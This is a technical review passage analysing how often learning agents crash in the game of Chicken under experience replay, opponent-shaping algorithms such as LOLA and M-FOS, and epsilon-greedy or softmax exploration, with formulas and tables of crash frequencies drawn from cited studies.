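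### Learning from old rounds

Deep Q-learning usually relies on *experience replay*, in which the agent stores past rounds and trains on random samples of them. This stabilizes training and lets the agent use each round several times. If the co-player is also learning, the stored rounds reflect how it used to behave. Foerster and colleagues argue that independent Q-learners can cope with a changing co-player if they track it gradually, but that replaying obsolete rounds would keep confusing them.

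In Chicken, old data can cause crashes. Suppose two agents have mostly swerved, and each has stored 10,000 rounds in which it tried going straight and the co-player swerved. Both now expect a higher payoff from going straight than from swerving, so they switch to it together. They keep crashing until crashes have replaced enough of the old rounds to bring the average payoff for going straight below the payoff from mutual swerving. With the -100 payoffs, that takes about 100 crashes. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, it takes more than 3,300, a third of the stored rounds.

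Old data can also make agents too cautious. If a co-player went straight half the time early in training and now does so 1% of the time, an agent that averages the early rounds values going straight at -49.5, even though the true value is now -0.01.

One of the two remedies that Foerster and colleagues propose would correct this exactly. It weights each stored round by the current probability of the co-player's action, divided by its probability when the round was stored. A stored crash would get a weight of 0.02 and a stored win 1.98, which gives a weighted average of -0.01. However, the weights can become very large. If the co-player's probability of going straight had instead risen from 1% to 50%, each of the few stored crashes would count 50 times, and the estimate would depend heavily on how many there happened to be. The agent also needs to know its co-player's action probabilities,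 which an independent learner normally doesn't know.

Their other remedy is a "fingerprint", an extra input that lets the network tell old rounds from new ones. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this input as the training iteration and exploration rate at the time of the round. Simpler approaches keep only recent rounds, as Leibo and colleagues do, or turn replay off, which requires more data.

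Foerster and colleagues tested their remedies in StarCraft battles, where all agents share one reward, and found that the remedies made replay work with several learners. It isn't clear how far this carries over to Chicken, where the agents need to learn to act differently from each other. The review also describes a method that trains all agents on the same stored periods at the same time. That makes sense for a team, but in Chicken it would remove one of the differences that could stop the agents from learning in lockstep.

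### A burst or a lasting cycle?

A temporary burst of crashes and a persistent cycle can look the same early in training. In a burst, crashes are frequent at first and fall to near zero once the agents have taken different roles. In a persistent cycle, crashes recur however long training lasts. A learning curve averaged over many updates would show rapid alternation as a steady 50%, so it helps to plot single updates and single runs.

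For separately trained deep networks, the evidence points to a burst of crashes that ends once the agents settle into roles. Reddi and Vinnicombe's Q-networks settled into roles even though they trained with experience replay and a target network, a second copy that changes more slowly to steady the learning. So replay doesn't necessarily trap agents in a cycle. The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained also split into roles in every run with naive learners.

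The much simpler agents in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* also split, even though they had a learning rate of 1 with payoffs of up to 40 and no sampling noise. The differences in their starting probabilities, which were mostly between 45% and 55%, were enough to separate them.

None of these experiments includes a count of crashes during training, and even a short burst could account for most of them. If a pair crashed in 25% of rounds during the first 1% of training and never again, it would have crashed in 0.25% of rounds overall, which is 25 times the mixed-equilibrium rate with the -100 payoffs.

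## Do agents that try to steer each other's learning crash more often?

Two agents that both try to steer each other's learning can crash far more often than two agents that don't. With the -100 payoffs, pairs using an algorithm called LOLA crashed in about 86% of rounds, while pairs of naive learners in the same study hardly crashed. A steering agent paired with a naive learner also rarely crashes, because the naive learner gives way. The outcome between two steering agents depends on the algorithm, and even on whether it calculates its gradient exactly or approximately.

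### How LOLA steers a co-player

LOLA stands for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Unlike a naive learner, which ignores its co-player's learning, a LOLA agent computes the gradient step that its co-player would take next as a naive learner, and evaluates its own payoff as if the co-player had already taken that step. It also differentiates through the step, which means it calculates how the step would change if its own policy were different. For these calculations, it needs to know its co-player's parameters and payoffs.

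In one-round Chicken, each agent needs only one parameter, its log-odds of going straight. Let x and y again be the two agents' probabilities of going straight, with K = (T - R) + (S - P). A naive co-player changes its log-odds by

$$\eta\,y(1-y)\,K(q^*-x)$$

where η is the *look-ahead rate*, the learning rate that the LOLA agent assumes its co-player has. If x is above q*, the co-player's step is towards swerving, and the step gets larger as x rises. A LOLA agent can therefore make its co-player swerve more by going straight more often.

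For small η, the LOLA agent's gradient is approximately

$$x(1-x)\Big\{\underbrace{K(q^*-y)}_{\text{ordinary}}+\eta\,y^2(1-y)^2\big[\underbrace{K^2(x-q^*)}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{K(R-S)+K^2x}_{\text{shaping}}\big]\Big\}$$

The ordinary term is the naive learner's gradient. The anticipation term accounts for the co-player's next step, and it pushes the agent towards going straight if x is above q*. The shaping term accounts for the agent's influence on that step, and in Chicken it always pushes the agent towards going straight.

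With the -100 payoffs, K is 100. If both agents start at 50% and η is 1, the ordinary term is -49, which pushes the agent strongly towards swerving. But anticipation adds 306 and shaping adds 319, so the agent moves towards going straight. The ordinary term grows with K and the other two grow roughly with K squared, so a worse crash can make a LOLA agent more aggressive.

This works if the co-player is a naive learner. If the co-player also uses LOLA, each agent predicts that the other will swerve, so both go straight. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes the same failure in a different game, where LOLA agents "enforce compliance by accelerating forwards".

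With a learning rate of 1, the mistake is also hard to undo. Even with the shaping term but no anticipation term, as in the original LOLA, one update raises each agent's log-odds of going straight from 0 to about 67, so both go straight practically every time. The gradient contains the factor x(1 - x), which is now practically zero, so neither agent can learn to swerve despite losing 100 points a round.

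### What happened when LOLA met LOLA

Lu and colleagues tested this with the -100 payoffs. They trained four algorithms against each other and against copies of themselves, running each pairing 10 times with batches of 4,096 games. The agents started with random policies and updated them 100 times, using exact payoffs and a learning rate of 1.

Besides naive learners and LOLA, the study included its own method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping). M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a game in which each move is a new policy. A small neural network takes both agents' current policies as input and outputs its own agent's next policy. The network is trained by trial and error to maximise the total payoff over all 100 steps, so it doesn't need a formula for how the co-player learns. The fourth algorithm, M-MAML, learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner.

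LOLA scored -85.96 against itself. Naive learners scored -0.0 against each other, and M-FOS scored -0.01 against itself. Dividing the sum of each pair's scores by -200 gives the crash frequencies:

| Pair | Score of first agent | Score of second agent | Crash frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA and LOLA | -85.96 | -85.96 | 85.96% |
| M-FOS with a learned starting policy and LOLA | 0.5 | -1.5 | 0.5% |
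| M-MAML and M-MAML | -0.15 | -0.15 | 0.15% |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | 0.86 | -1.08 | 0.11% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | -0.94 | 0.87 | 0.035% |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.97 | -1.03 | 0.03% |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.94 | -0.97 | 0.015% |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.01% |
| M-MAML and LOLA | -0.42 | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| M-MAML and naive learner | 0.27 | -0.27 | 0% |
| Naive learner and naive learner | -0.0 | -0.0 | 0% |

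Most scores have two decimals, so rounding could change these frequencies by up to 0.005 percentage points. The scores for the two naive learners and for M-FOS with a learned starting policy have only one decimal, so rounding could change their frequencies by up to 0.05 points.

Two LOLA agents crashed more than 170 times as often as any other pair. Against a naive learner, LOLA worked as designed. It went straight nearly all the time while the naive learner swerved, and they crashed in about one round in 7,000.

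If these averages included the first step of random play, with its 25% crash rate, as one of 100 steps, it would add 0.25 percentage points to the crash frequency of every pair that started at random. The scores for pairs of naive learners, pairs of M-FOS agents, and LOLA with a naive learner all imply crash frequencies far below 0.25%, so the averages must exclude that step. The 86% for LOLA therefore comes from what the agents learned to do, and including one random step would hardly change it anyway.

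We can't tell from the scores whether every pair crashed 86% of the time or 86% of pairs crashed constantly. The second is more likely, because a pair that goes straight together gets stuck doing so. A pair can avoid this if its agents start with sufficiently different chances of going straight. If one starts at 88% and the other at 30%, the ordinary term outweighs the other two for the more cautious agent, and that agent swerves.

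### Committing first

M-FOS did worse against LOLA than against any other algorithm. Both began with random policies, but LOLA went straight after its first update, so M-FOS did best by swerving. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS also learn its starting policy, its score rose from -0.94 to 0.5 and LOLA's fell from 0.87 to -1.5.

Those two scores could arise if M-FOS goes straight from the first step, and LOLA goes straight half the time in that step and then swerves for the other 99. M-FOS would then average 0.495 and LOLA -1.495, which round to the published scores. In that case, all the crashes happened in the first step, and these scores include the starting policies, unlike the others.

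LOLA swerves here because the anticipation and shaping terms both contain the factor y²(1 - y)². If the co-player already goes straight nearly every time, this factor is close to zero, leaving only the ordinary term, which favours swerving. LOLA is therefore aggressive towards co-players whose policies it can still change and gives way to one that has already committed to going straight. Two LOLA agents that start at random commit at the same moment, so neither can respond in time.

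*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* compares this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In its simulations, a steering agent that assumed a higher learning rate for its co-player often got the co-player to swerve almost every time. But looking further ahead didn't always help. A LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 beat an agent with a rate of 1 by 33.0 points to 9.8, and an agent with a rate of 10 by 39.4 to 1.0.

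The paper treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. Each has a reason to choose a look-ahead rate of 3, but two agents that steer each other at that rate average only about 21 points each, compared with 20 for naive learners. Some versions of the algorithm leave both agents much worse off.

### When an approximation causes the crash

The formula above for LOLA's gradient uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates the payoff as changing in a straight line with the co-player's policy. *Exact* LOLA instead calculates the payoff at the co-player's predicted new policy.

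*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared Taylor LOLA with exact LOLA using the -100 payoffs. At high look-ahead rates, Taylor LOLA crashed, while exact LOLA swerved. Chicken was the only game tested in which the two versions learned to behave differently.

The cause is visible in a single update. If both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight, each has an average payoff of -25. With a look-ahead rate of 1, the naive co-player's predicted step cuts its chance of going straight to about 5 in a million. The straight-line approximation multiplies the size of that step by the current slope of the payoff, which gives a predicted gain of 156 points. This would raise the agent's average payoff to 131, although the highest possible payoff in the game is 1 and the correct average after the step is 0.5.

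Exact LOLA doesn't make this error. It predicts that the co-player will swerve almost every time anyway, so it gains almost nothing by putting more pressure on the co-player. Its first update raises its own chance of going straight from 50% to only 56%, while Taylor LOLA's first update raises it to almost 100%.

Lu and colleagues' paper gives the exact formula for LOLA, but the agent they describe heads straight with high probability after one update, which fits the Taylor approximation. Their code may have used the approximation, or another difference in the setup may explain the mismatch. Either way, two studies of "LOLA" in Chicken can get nearly opposite crash frequencies.

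Willi and colleagues also tested algorithms meant to correct LOLA's false assumption about its co-player. A higher-order version, HOLA, treats the co-player as a LOLA agent, or as one that predicts LOLA agents, and so on. Competitive gradient descent (CGD) calculates both agents' updates together, as the equilibrium of a simplified version of the game. Their own method, COLA, trains neural networks to produce consistent updates, meaning that each agent's update is the right one given the update the other agent will actually make. All three swerved at high look-ahead rates.

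Consistency doesn't explain which algorithms crashed, though. Willi and colleagues measured how far each one was from being consistent at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, and found errors of 0.03 for COLA, 475 for SOS, 2,330 for CGD and 4,320 for a fourth-order HOLA. SOS crashed, but CGD and HOLA did not, despite much larger errors. Willi and colleagues also prove that consistent agents can behave "arrogantly" in other games, meaning that they try to shape the co-player without adapting to being shaped.

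SOS (stable opponent shaping) is the most surprising failure, because its designers built it to prevent this arrogance. It reduces the shaping term whenever that term would turn the update against the combined ordinary and anticipation terms. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* explains why this doesn't help in Chicken. When both agents are going straight, the ordinary term favours swerving, but the anticipation term can outweigh it because it is calculated as if the co-player were about to swerve. The combination that SOS protects then already favours going straight.

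The paper found this with its own payoffs before Willi and colleagues published their results. Both LOLA and SOS ended in mutual crashes with the approximate versions and a high look-ahead rate. With the exact versions, SOS pairs always split into the same fixed roles as naive learners, and LOLA pairs at intermediate look-ahead rates most often ended up both swerving.

The look-ahead rate matters as much as the approximation. When both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight and play with the -100 payoffs, Taylor LOLA's first update makes going straight more likely only if the look-ahead rate is above about 0.08. Without the shaping term, the threshold is about 0.16. Willi and colleagues plotted results for rates of 0.04, which is below both thresholds, and 0.5, which is above both. Below the thresholds, the agents initially learn much like naive learners.

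Agents trained with exact LOLA may also crash more often during training than at the end of it. With a look-ahead rate of 1 and two identical agents that start out going straight half the time, each update makes both slightly more likely to go straight. After 12 updates, each goes straight about 91% of the time, so they crash in 83% of rounds. If the agents differ slightly, one should eventually swerve. Willi and colleagues started their agents from random policies, so the agents would have differed, but they don't report how many crashes happened before the agents settled.

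### Steering a language model

The LOLA, SOS and COLA results all come from policies with a few parameters, not deep networks. M-FOS uses a neural network, but only to choose an equally simple policy. These agents could also calculate their gradients exactly. A deep network trained with LOLA has to estimate second derivatives from sampled games, and Lu and colleagues note that these estimates are usually noisy. Noise might break the symmetry that makes two LOLA agents commit together, and smaller steps might keep the approximation accurate. But a deep network could still learn to go straight almost always, and its gradient would then vanish in the same way. The published results don't show which effect is stronger.

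Garcia Segura and colleagues come closest to a test with deep networks. Their method, ShapeLLM, applies the idea behind M-FOS to a language model. The *shaper* plays five episodes of 20 rounds against a naive learner that updates after every episode. The shaper updates only after all five, so its reward includes the effect of its early play on its co-player's learning. It also sees a running count of all outcomes.

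After training, the shaper averaged 2.98 points per round and its co-player 1.01. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and -5, this gives a crash frequency of 0.07%, though rounding means it could be anywhere from zero to 0.14%. In pairs of naive learners, either agent could end up with the higher-scoring role, but the shaper got it in all five runs, and the crash frequency remained close to zero.

This held when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the setup. They trained shapers against co-players that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper's and co-player's averages added up to 4.00 in each case. The sum was also 4.00 when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, when it listed the actions in reverse order, and when games were lengthened to 50 or 100 rounds. With the actions reversed, the shaper averaged only 2.77, because in one run it never tried going straight and both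 agents always swerved. Allowing for rounding, the crash frequency was at most 0.07% in each of these tests.

These frequencies all describe pairs after training. During training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, which forced its co-player to swerve instead. That presumably caused some crashes before the co-player learned to swerve, particularly with co-players that initially went straight most of the time. The paper plots the joint outcomes during training but doesn't give a crash count.

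### What two shapers would do

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shapers only against naive learners, and no later study seems to have paired two language-model shapers in Chicken. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that two M-FOS agents playing each other crashed in about 0.01% of rounds, the same rate as at the mixed equilibrium.

M-FOS avoids LOLA's failure because it learns from what its co-player actually does. LOLA's prediction that the co-player will yield is built into its formula, so crashes can't correct it. When two M-FOS agents both go straight, the losses reduce the total payoff they're trained to maximise. The training schedule also helped. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because training two M-FOS agents together from the start is unstable and depends heavily on the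 starting policies.

Two ShapeLLM agents trained together would probably also learn to avoid crashes. Neither would update during a five-episode trial, so neither could steer the other's learning until the trial ended. They would in effect be two independent learners with a longer memory, and pairs of independent learners usually settle into different roles. But each would play 100 rounds between updates instead of 20, so if they started by crashing, they could crash up to five times as often per update until they settled into those roles.

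Two shapers that had each trained against a naive learner would have learned that going straight makes a co-player yield. If they then played each other and neither changed its policy, they would crash in almost every round.

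## Does exploration noise cause crashes or prevent them?

Exploration noise can cause crashes or prevent them. With the -100 payoffs, two epsilon-greedy agents that explore in 10% of rounds should crash in 0.25% of rounds, while two that explore in only 1% should crash in 0.5%. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, less exploration always means fewer crashes. These figures come from theory, because published simulations of exploration in Chicken report average rewards or action probabilities, not crash counts.

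### How random actions change the best reply

Suppose two epsilon-greedy agents have settled into roles. Each takes its lower-rated action with probability ε/2. The agent that yields still goes straight in ε/2 of rounds, and its co-player goes straight in the other 1 - ε/2. They crash with frequency

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

At an exploration rate of 0.1, that is 4.75% of rounds, even though both agents have learned their roles perfectly.

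But noise also changes which action is better. With the -100 payoffs, swerving is better if the co-player goes straight in more than 1% of rounds, and a yielding co-player with an exploration rate of ε = 0.1 does so in 5%. Against that co-player, going straight earns -4.05 points on average and swerving earns -0.05, so the aggressive agent should learn to swerve as well. The pair then crashes only when both go straight at random in the same round, with probability (ε/2)², or 0.25%.

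Fixed roles last only if ε/2 is below both q* and 1 - q*. With the -100 payoffs, the exploration rate ε must be below 0.02. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, q* is 1/2, so a pair does best in fixed roles at any exploration rate below 1, the rate at which the agents choose completely at random.

| Exploration rate | Crash frequency, -100 payoffs | Crash frequency, 3-2-1-0 payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
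| 0.5 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 4.75% |
| Just above 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Just below 0.02 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.50% | 0.50% |

When a crash is mild, noise can make both agents more aggressive. With payoffs of 8, 1, 0 and -1, q* is 87.5%, so going straight is the better reply if the co-player goes straight less often than that. The agents can keep separate roles, with one going straight and the other swerving, only up to an exploration rate of 0.25. At 0.3, even a co-player that always prefers to go straight does so in only 85% of rounds. Both agents therefore learn to go straight, and they crash in 72% of rounds.

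All of this assumes that each agent's estimates are close to the true averages, which requires a low learning rate. With the -100 payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1, one crash lowers the estimated value of going straight from 1 to -9.1. About 22 tries against a swerver bring it back above zero, and the agent then prefers going straight again. If the co-player goes straight in 5% of rounds, nearly a third of crashes will be followed by 22 tries without another crash. The agent would therefore keep returning to going straight and crash in more than 0.25% of rounds.

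### Lowering exploration during training

Most training runs start with a high exploration rate and lower it. With the -100 payoffs, the crash frequency should first fall as exploration does, reaching about 0.01% at an exploration rate of 0.02. Below that rate, one agent does better by going straight, so the agents settle into roles, with one going straight and the other swerving, and the crash frequency jumps to about 1%. It then shrinks towards zero as exploration does. For any payoffs with q* below one half, the jump is from q*² to q*(1 - q*). With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, q* is one half, so the two are equal and there is no jump.

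Most of the crashes still happen early on. If the exploration rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 and the agents always adapt at once, they crash in 8.3% of all training rounds with the -100 payoffs and in 16.7% with the 3-2-1-0 payoffs. The rounds after the jump contribute only about 0.01 percentage points of the 8.3%.

The final exploration rate also matters. With the -100 payoffs, a schedule that ends at 0.1, like that of Leibo and colleagues, would leave both agents swerving. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a deep Q-network whose exploration rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01. In Chicken with the -100 payoffs, that schedule would fall below the threshold, making it possible for one agent to go straight while the other swerves.

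Agents can also pass the threshold too quickly to learn from it. One schedule in *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) multiplies the exploration rate by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.999, the rate falls to 0.02 after about 3,900 rounds. From then on, each agent will try going straight at random only about ten more times, however long training continues. If a recent crash has left a low estimate for going straight, ten tries may not be enough to correct it. Both agents would then swerve forever, although either could gain by going straight.

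*The Illusion of Collusion* found that whether learning algorithms collude also depends on the exploration schedule. Algorithms with a constant exploration rate always competed in the long run, while some pairs with a decaying rate colluded and others competed.

The two agents may also explore at different rates. With the -100 payoffs, suppose one agent's exploration rate drops below 0.02 while its co-player's is still 0.1. The co-player goes straight in at least 5% of rounds, so the first agent does best to keep swerving, and the co-player then does best to go straight. The agent that stops exploring first gets the worse role, as a faster learner does when both start out going straight too often.

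This gives each agent a reason to keep exploring. An agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 averages 0.95 points against one that doesn't explore, which averages -0.95. If both have a rate of 0.1, each averages -0.25. An agent facing a co-player at 0.1 could cut its average loss to 0.11 by lowering its rate to 0.03, but if it lowered its rate to zero, it would average -0.95.

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) found that an agent's best exploration rate was high when the others explored little and low when they explored a lot. The paper's explanation is that when others explore little, rewards keep shifting, and an agent that explores more notices sooner that an option has become good again. When others explore a lot, rewards are noisy but roughly constant on average, so there's less to gain from exploring.

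### What epsilon-greedy learners did in simulations

Agents may never reach a pair of roles, even if it is stable. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) models two Q-learners with infinitely small learning steps, which removes the sampling noise but keeps the effect of exploration on average rewards. It sorts all two-player, two-action games by how such learners behave. In the class that contains Chicken, some starting Q-values lead the learners to one of the pure equilibria, while others make them cycle forever.

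The cycles arise because a Q-learner updates an action's estimated value only when it takes that action. When an agent starts to prefer a different action, it rarely updates its estimate for the old one, which can stay high long after that action has stopped being a good reply. The agent eventually returns to the old action, which can start another cycle.

Wunder and colleagues simulated a game in which a player scores 20 for going straight against a swerver, 15 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. A crash scores only one point less than swerving alone, so q* is 83%, and a pair at the mixed equilibrium would crash in 69% of rounds. The exploration rate was 0.1, well below the limit of 0.33 for these payoffs, so roles would be stable and the pair would crash in 4.75% of rounds.

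The learners "sometimes" converged. When they cycled, they averaged at least 5.7 points per round, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium and 1 for the yielding player at a pure equilibrium. If both players averaged at least 5.7, they crashed in at most 62% of rounds, and possibly far fewer. A gradient-based learner in the same game always ended in a pure equilibrium, which suggests that the cycling comes from how epsilon-greedy Q-learning updates its estimates rather than from Chicken itself.

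An exploration threshold also appeared in simulations of another game. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* studied Q-learners playing against themselves, with win-stay, lose-shift as the cooperative policy. At an exploration rate of 0.2, that policy was no longer stable and no run achieved cooperation. Lower exploration rates and smaller learning steps made cooperation more likely.

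*Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning* (2024) comes closer to Chicken, because the snowdrift game ranks its payoffs in the same order. Q-learners on a lattice play with their nearest neighbours, and in some areas neighbours settle on opposite actions. The study reports how often agents cooperate on average, but this doesn't determine how often they crash. If half of the agents go straight, no pairs crash when those agents form a perfect checkerboard, but a quarter of the pairs crash when they are scattered at random.

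Exploration may cause fewer crashes in games with many steps than in one-round games. In Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid world, an agent chooses a move in every frame, so one random move rarely makes an agent that has learned to step aside go straight across instead. The one-round formulas count every random choice as a complete decision to go straight, so they probably overstate the noise in such a game. A random move at the wrong moment could still cause a collision.

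### Softmax policies

*Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* points out that epsilon-greedy exploration leads to different learning dynamics than softmax exploration. Writing τ for the temperature and K again for (T - R) + (S - P), two softmax learners stop changing when

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{K(q^*-y)}{\tau},\qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\frac{K(q^*-x)}{\tau}$$

These are the *logit equations*. The right-hand side of each is the average advantage of going straight, divided by the temperature. If there is no advantage, the agent goes straight half the time. A large advantage or a low temperature makes its choice nearly certain.

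Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analysed how the solutions change with temperature. ("Boltzmann" is another name for softmax.) Above a critical temperature, all learners end up at a single solution. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, the two agents go straight equally often at that solution. Below the critical temperature there are three solutions. The symmetric one is unstable, and the two stable ones are versions of the roles, with one agent going straight more often than the other.

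The critical temperature depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the other. If one agent goes straight slightly more often, its co-player goes straight less often by Kx(1 - x)/τ times as much. If that factor is below 1, the difference fades as the agents respond to each other. If it is above 1, the difference grows. Roles therefore dissolve once

$$\tau\ge Kx(1-x)$$

where x is the probability that solves the logit equation when both agents are equal.

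With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, K is 2 and x is always one half, so the roles disappear at a temperature of 0.5. With the -100 payoffs, solving the two equations together gives a temperature of 17.5 and an x of 22.5%. At that temperature, swerving earns about 21.5 points more on average, but the agents choose so randomly that they still crash in 5.1% of rounds.

| Temperature, -100 payoffs | Agents' probabilities of going straight | Crash frequency |
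|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.3% and 40.3% | 16.2% |
| 50 | 34.1% and 34.1% | 11.6% |
| 17.5 | 22.5% and 22.5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 50.8% and 0.7% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 73.1% and almost 0% | almost 0% |

The agents settle into roles without a jump in crashes. Kianercy and Galstyan show that in symmetric games like Chicken, the two agents' probabilities separate gradually as the temperature falls below the critical value. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, the crash frequency stays at 25% down to a temperature of 0.5, then falls to 12.4% at 0.4 and 2.1% at 0.25.

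Softmax agents crash less at low temperatures because they rarely take actions that lose many points. At a temperature of 1, the aggressive agent still swerves in 27% of rounds, but loses only one point each time. The yielding agent would lose about 73 points on average by going straight, so it almost never does. An epsilon-greedy agent takes its lower-rated action equally often whether it would lose 1 point or 99. The temperature is in the same units as the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten would raise the critical temperature tenfold but leave the epsilon threshold unchanged.

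Kianercy and Galstyan also prove that softmax learners can't cycle forever at any positive temperature. They say epsilon-greedy learners fail to converge because they switch abruptly between favourite actions. But their model assumes that an agent updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed, even if it rarely takes one of them. An ordinary Q-learner at a low temperature would hardly ever go straight again after a crash, so it could take far longer to reach the predicted roles. In their Hawk-Dove example, with payoffs of 1, 0, -1 and -3, the condition above gives a critical temperature of about 0.73. They describe the solutions but don't report crash frequencies.

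### Does noise decide who yields?

If we lower the temperature, we can predict that roles will form but not which agent will get which role. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies this question in games with several equilibria. It proves that softmax learners converge to solutions of the logit equations in every *potential game*, meaning a game where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own action. Every symmetric game with two players and two actions is a potential game, so the proof covers Chicken.

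The simulations used two exploration schedules. One starts high and falls steadily to zero, and the other starts low, rises to a peak and then falls to zero. In the Stag Hunt, enough exploration by even one agent moved the pair to the safer equilibrium, and the pair stayed there after exploration ended. In the battle of the sexes, the outcome depended on both agents' schedules.

Chicken resembles the battle of the sexes if we swap the names of one driver's actions, because both drivers then want to "match" but each prefers a different match. Leonardos and Piliouras don't simulate Chicken, and its symmetry makes it a special case in which neither pure equilibrium is safer than the other, so small differences between the agents or their schedules should decide who yields. With the -100 payoffs, the agent that lowers its exploration temperature first would yield, for the same reason as with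 epsilon-greedy exploration.

Raising the exploration rate again could also undo roles that have already formed. If it went from 0.01 back to 0.1 with the -100 payoffs, the pair would crash in up to 4.75% of rounds until the aggressive agent learned to swerve. When the rate fell again, the agents could end up with their roles reversed.

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) proposes a schedule for softmax learners that lowers the exploration rate of one agent at a time, choosing the agent whose exploration currently moves the group furthest from equilibrium, and stops when learning no longer converges. In Chicken, lowering the rates separately would presumably help break the tie, though it would also influence which agent gets the better role.

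### Switching the noise off after training

If epsilon-greedy agents have learned roles and then always take their higher-rated action, the crashes stop. With the -100 payoffs, agents trained at an exploration rate of 0.1 would also stop crashing, but only because both swerve. If they kept learning without exploration noise, one of them would soon go straight.

In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), agents explore for a fixed budget during training and then all choose greedily. Each agent learns only from rounds in which every agent took the same action, so in Chicken it would compare mutual swerving with a crash and learn to swerve. Other agents' exploration would affect how quickly it learned this but not what it learned. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the method on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a simulated fishery, not on Chicken, and acknowledge that agents trained this way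 are vulnerable to defection.

Switching off the noise can also make crashes much more frequent. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs and a temperature above 0.5, both actions earn the same on average, so tiny errors in the estimates determine which one each agent prefers. If those errors are independent, a quarter of pairs would crash in every round once the agents became greedy. With payoffs of 8, 1, 0 and -1 and an exploration rate of 0.3, both agents learn to prefer going straight, and their crash rate rises from 72% to 100% when exploration stops.

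Other agents keep their randomness when they are tested. Lu and colleagues trained policies that assign a probability to each action, so any randomness left after training affects the published scores. But no fixed exploration rate keeps these probabilities above zero, so learning can make a harmful action as rare as it needs to be. This helps explain how most of their pairs crashed much less often than the 0.25% expected from epsilon-greedy agents with an exploration rate of 0.1.

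## How does the size of the crash penalty change the frequency?

A larger crash penalty makes crashes rarer among agents that randomise, but makes no difference to a trained pair in fixed roles, which doesn't crash at any penalty. Training programs commonly rescale rewards or clip extreme ones, so agents often learn from a different penalty than the one in the game's rules. With the -100 payoffs, clipping can raise the crash frequency from 0.25% to 90%.

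### A larger penalty is not a larger scale

Suppose each player gets +1 for going straight against a swerver, 0 for mutual swerving, -1 for swerving alone and -c for a crash. At the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight with probability q* = 1/c, so the pair crashes in 1/c² of rounds. Both reference games fit this pattern, with c = 100 for the -100 payoffs and c = 2 for the 3-2-1-0 payoffs after subtracting 2 from each.

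Multiplying the crash penalty c by ten makes crashes a hundred times less frequent. The players' average loss also falls, from 0.1 points a round at c = 10 to 0.01 at c = 100.

Learning agents respond less neatly. The table compares the mixed equilibrium with one softmax network that plays both sides and with two separate epsilon-greedy learners:

| Cost of a crash | Mixed equilibrium | One softmax network, temperature 1 | Two epsilon-greedy learners, exploration rate 0.1 |
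|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 4.75% |
| 10 | 1% | 5.0% | 4.75% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 0.25% |

The softmax network crashes less as the penalty rises, but at a penalty of 1,000 it still crashes about 37 times as often as players at the mixed equilibrium. At an exploration rate of 0.1, if the penalty is below 20 points, one epsilon-greedy agent keeps going straight while the other swerves. If it is higher, both swerve. The size of the penalty doesn't otherwise affect how often they crash.

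The penalty also has little effect on how quickly two separate learners split into roles. In the replicator model, the gap between them grows at a rate of (c - 1)/c near q*, where c is the crash penalty. The rate is 0.5 when c is 2 and 0.99 when c is 100, so raising the penalty above 2 can at most double the speed.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number, unlike changing the crash penalty alone, leaves q* and all the equilibria unchanged. It also doesn't affect which action an epsilon-greedy agent ends up preferring. But it does affect an *entropy-regularised* agent, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The weight on that bonus acts as a temperature, so dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold.

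For the shared softmax network with the -100 payoffs, the logit equation at temperature 1 is

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=1-100x$$

The solution is x = 4.1%, so the network goes straight in 4.1% of rounds and crashes in 0.17%. Dividing the rewards by ten leaves the game strategically the same but changes the right-hand side of the equation to 0.1 - 10x. The network then goes straight in 16.9% of rounds and crashes in 2.9%, 17 times as often as before.

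Two separate softmax learners are also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. At temperature 1, dividing the rewards by 100, so that a crash scores -1, is enough to make them lose their roles.

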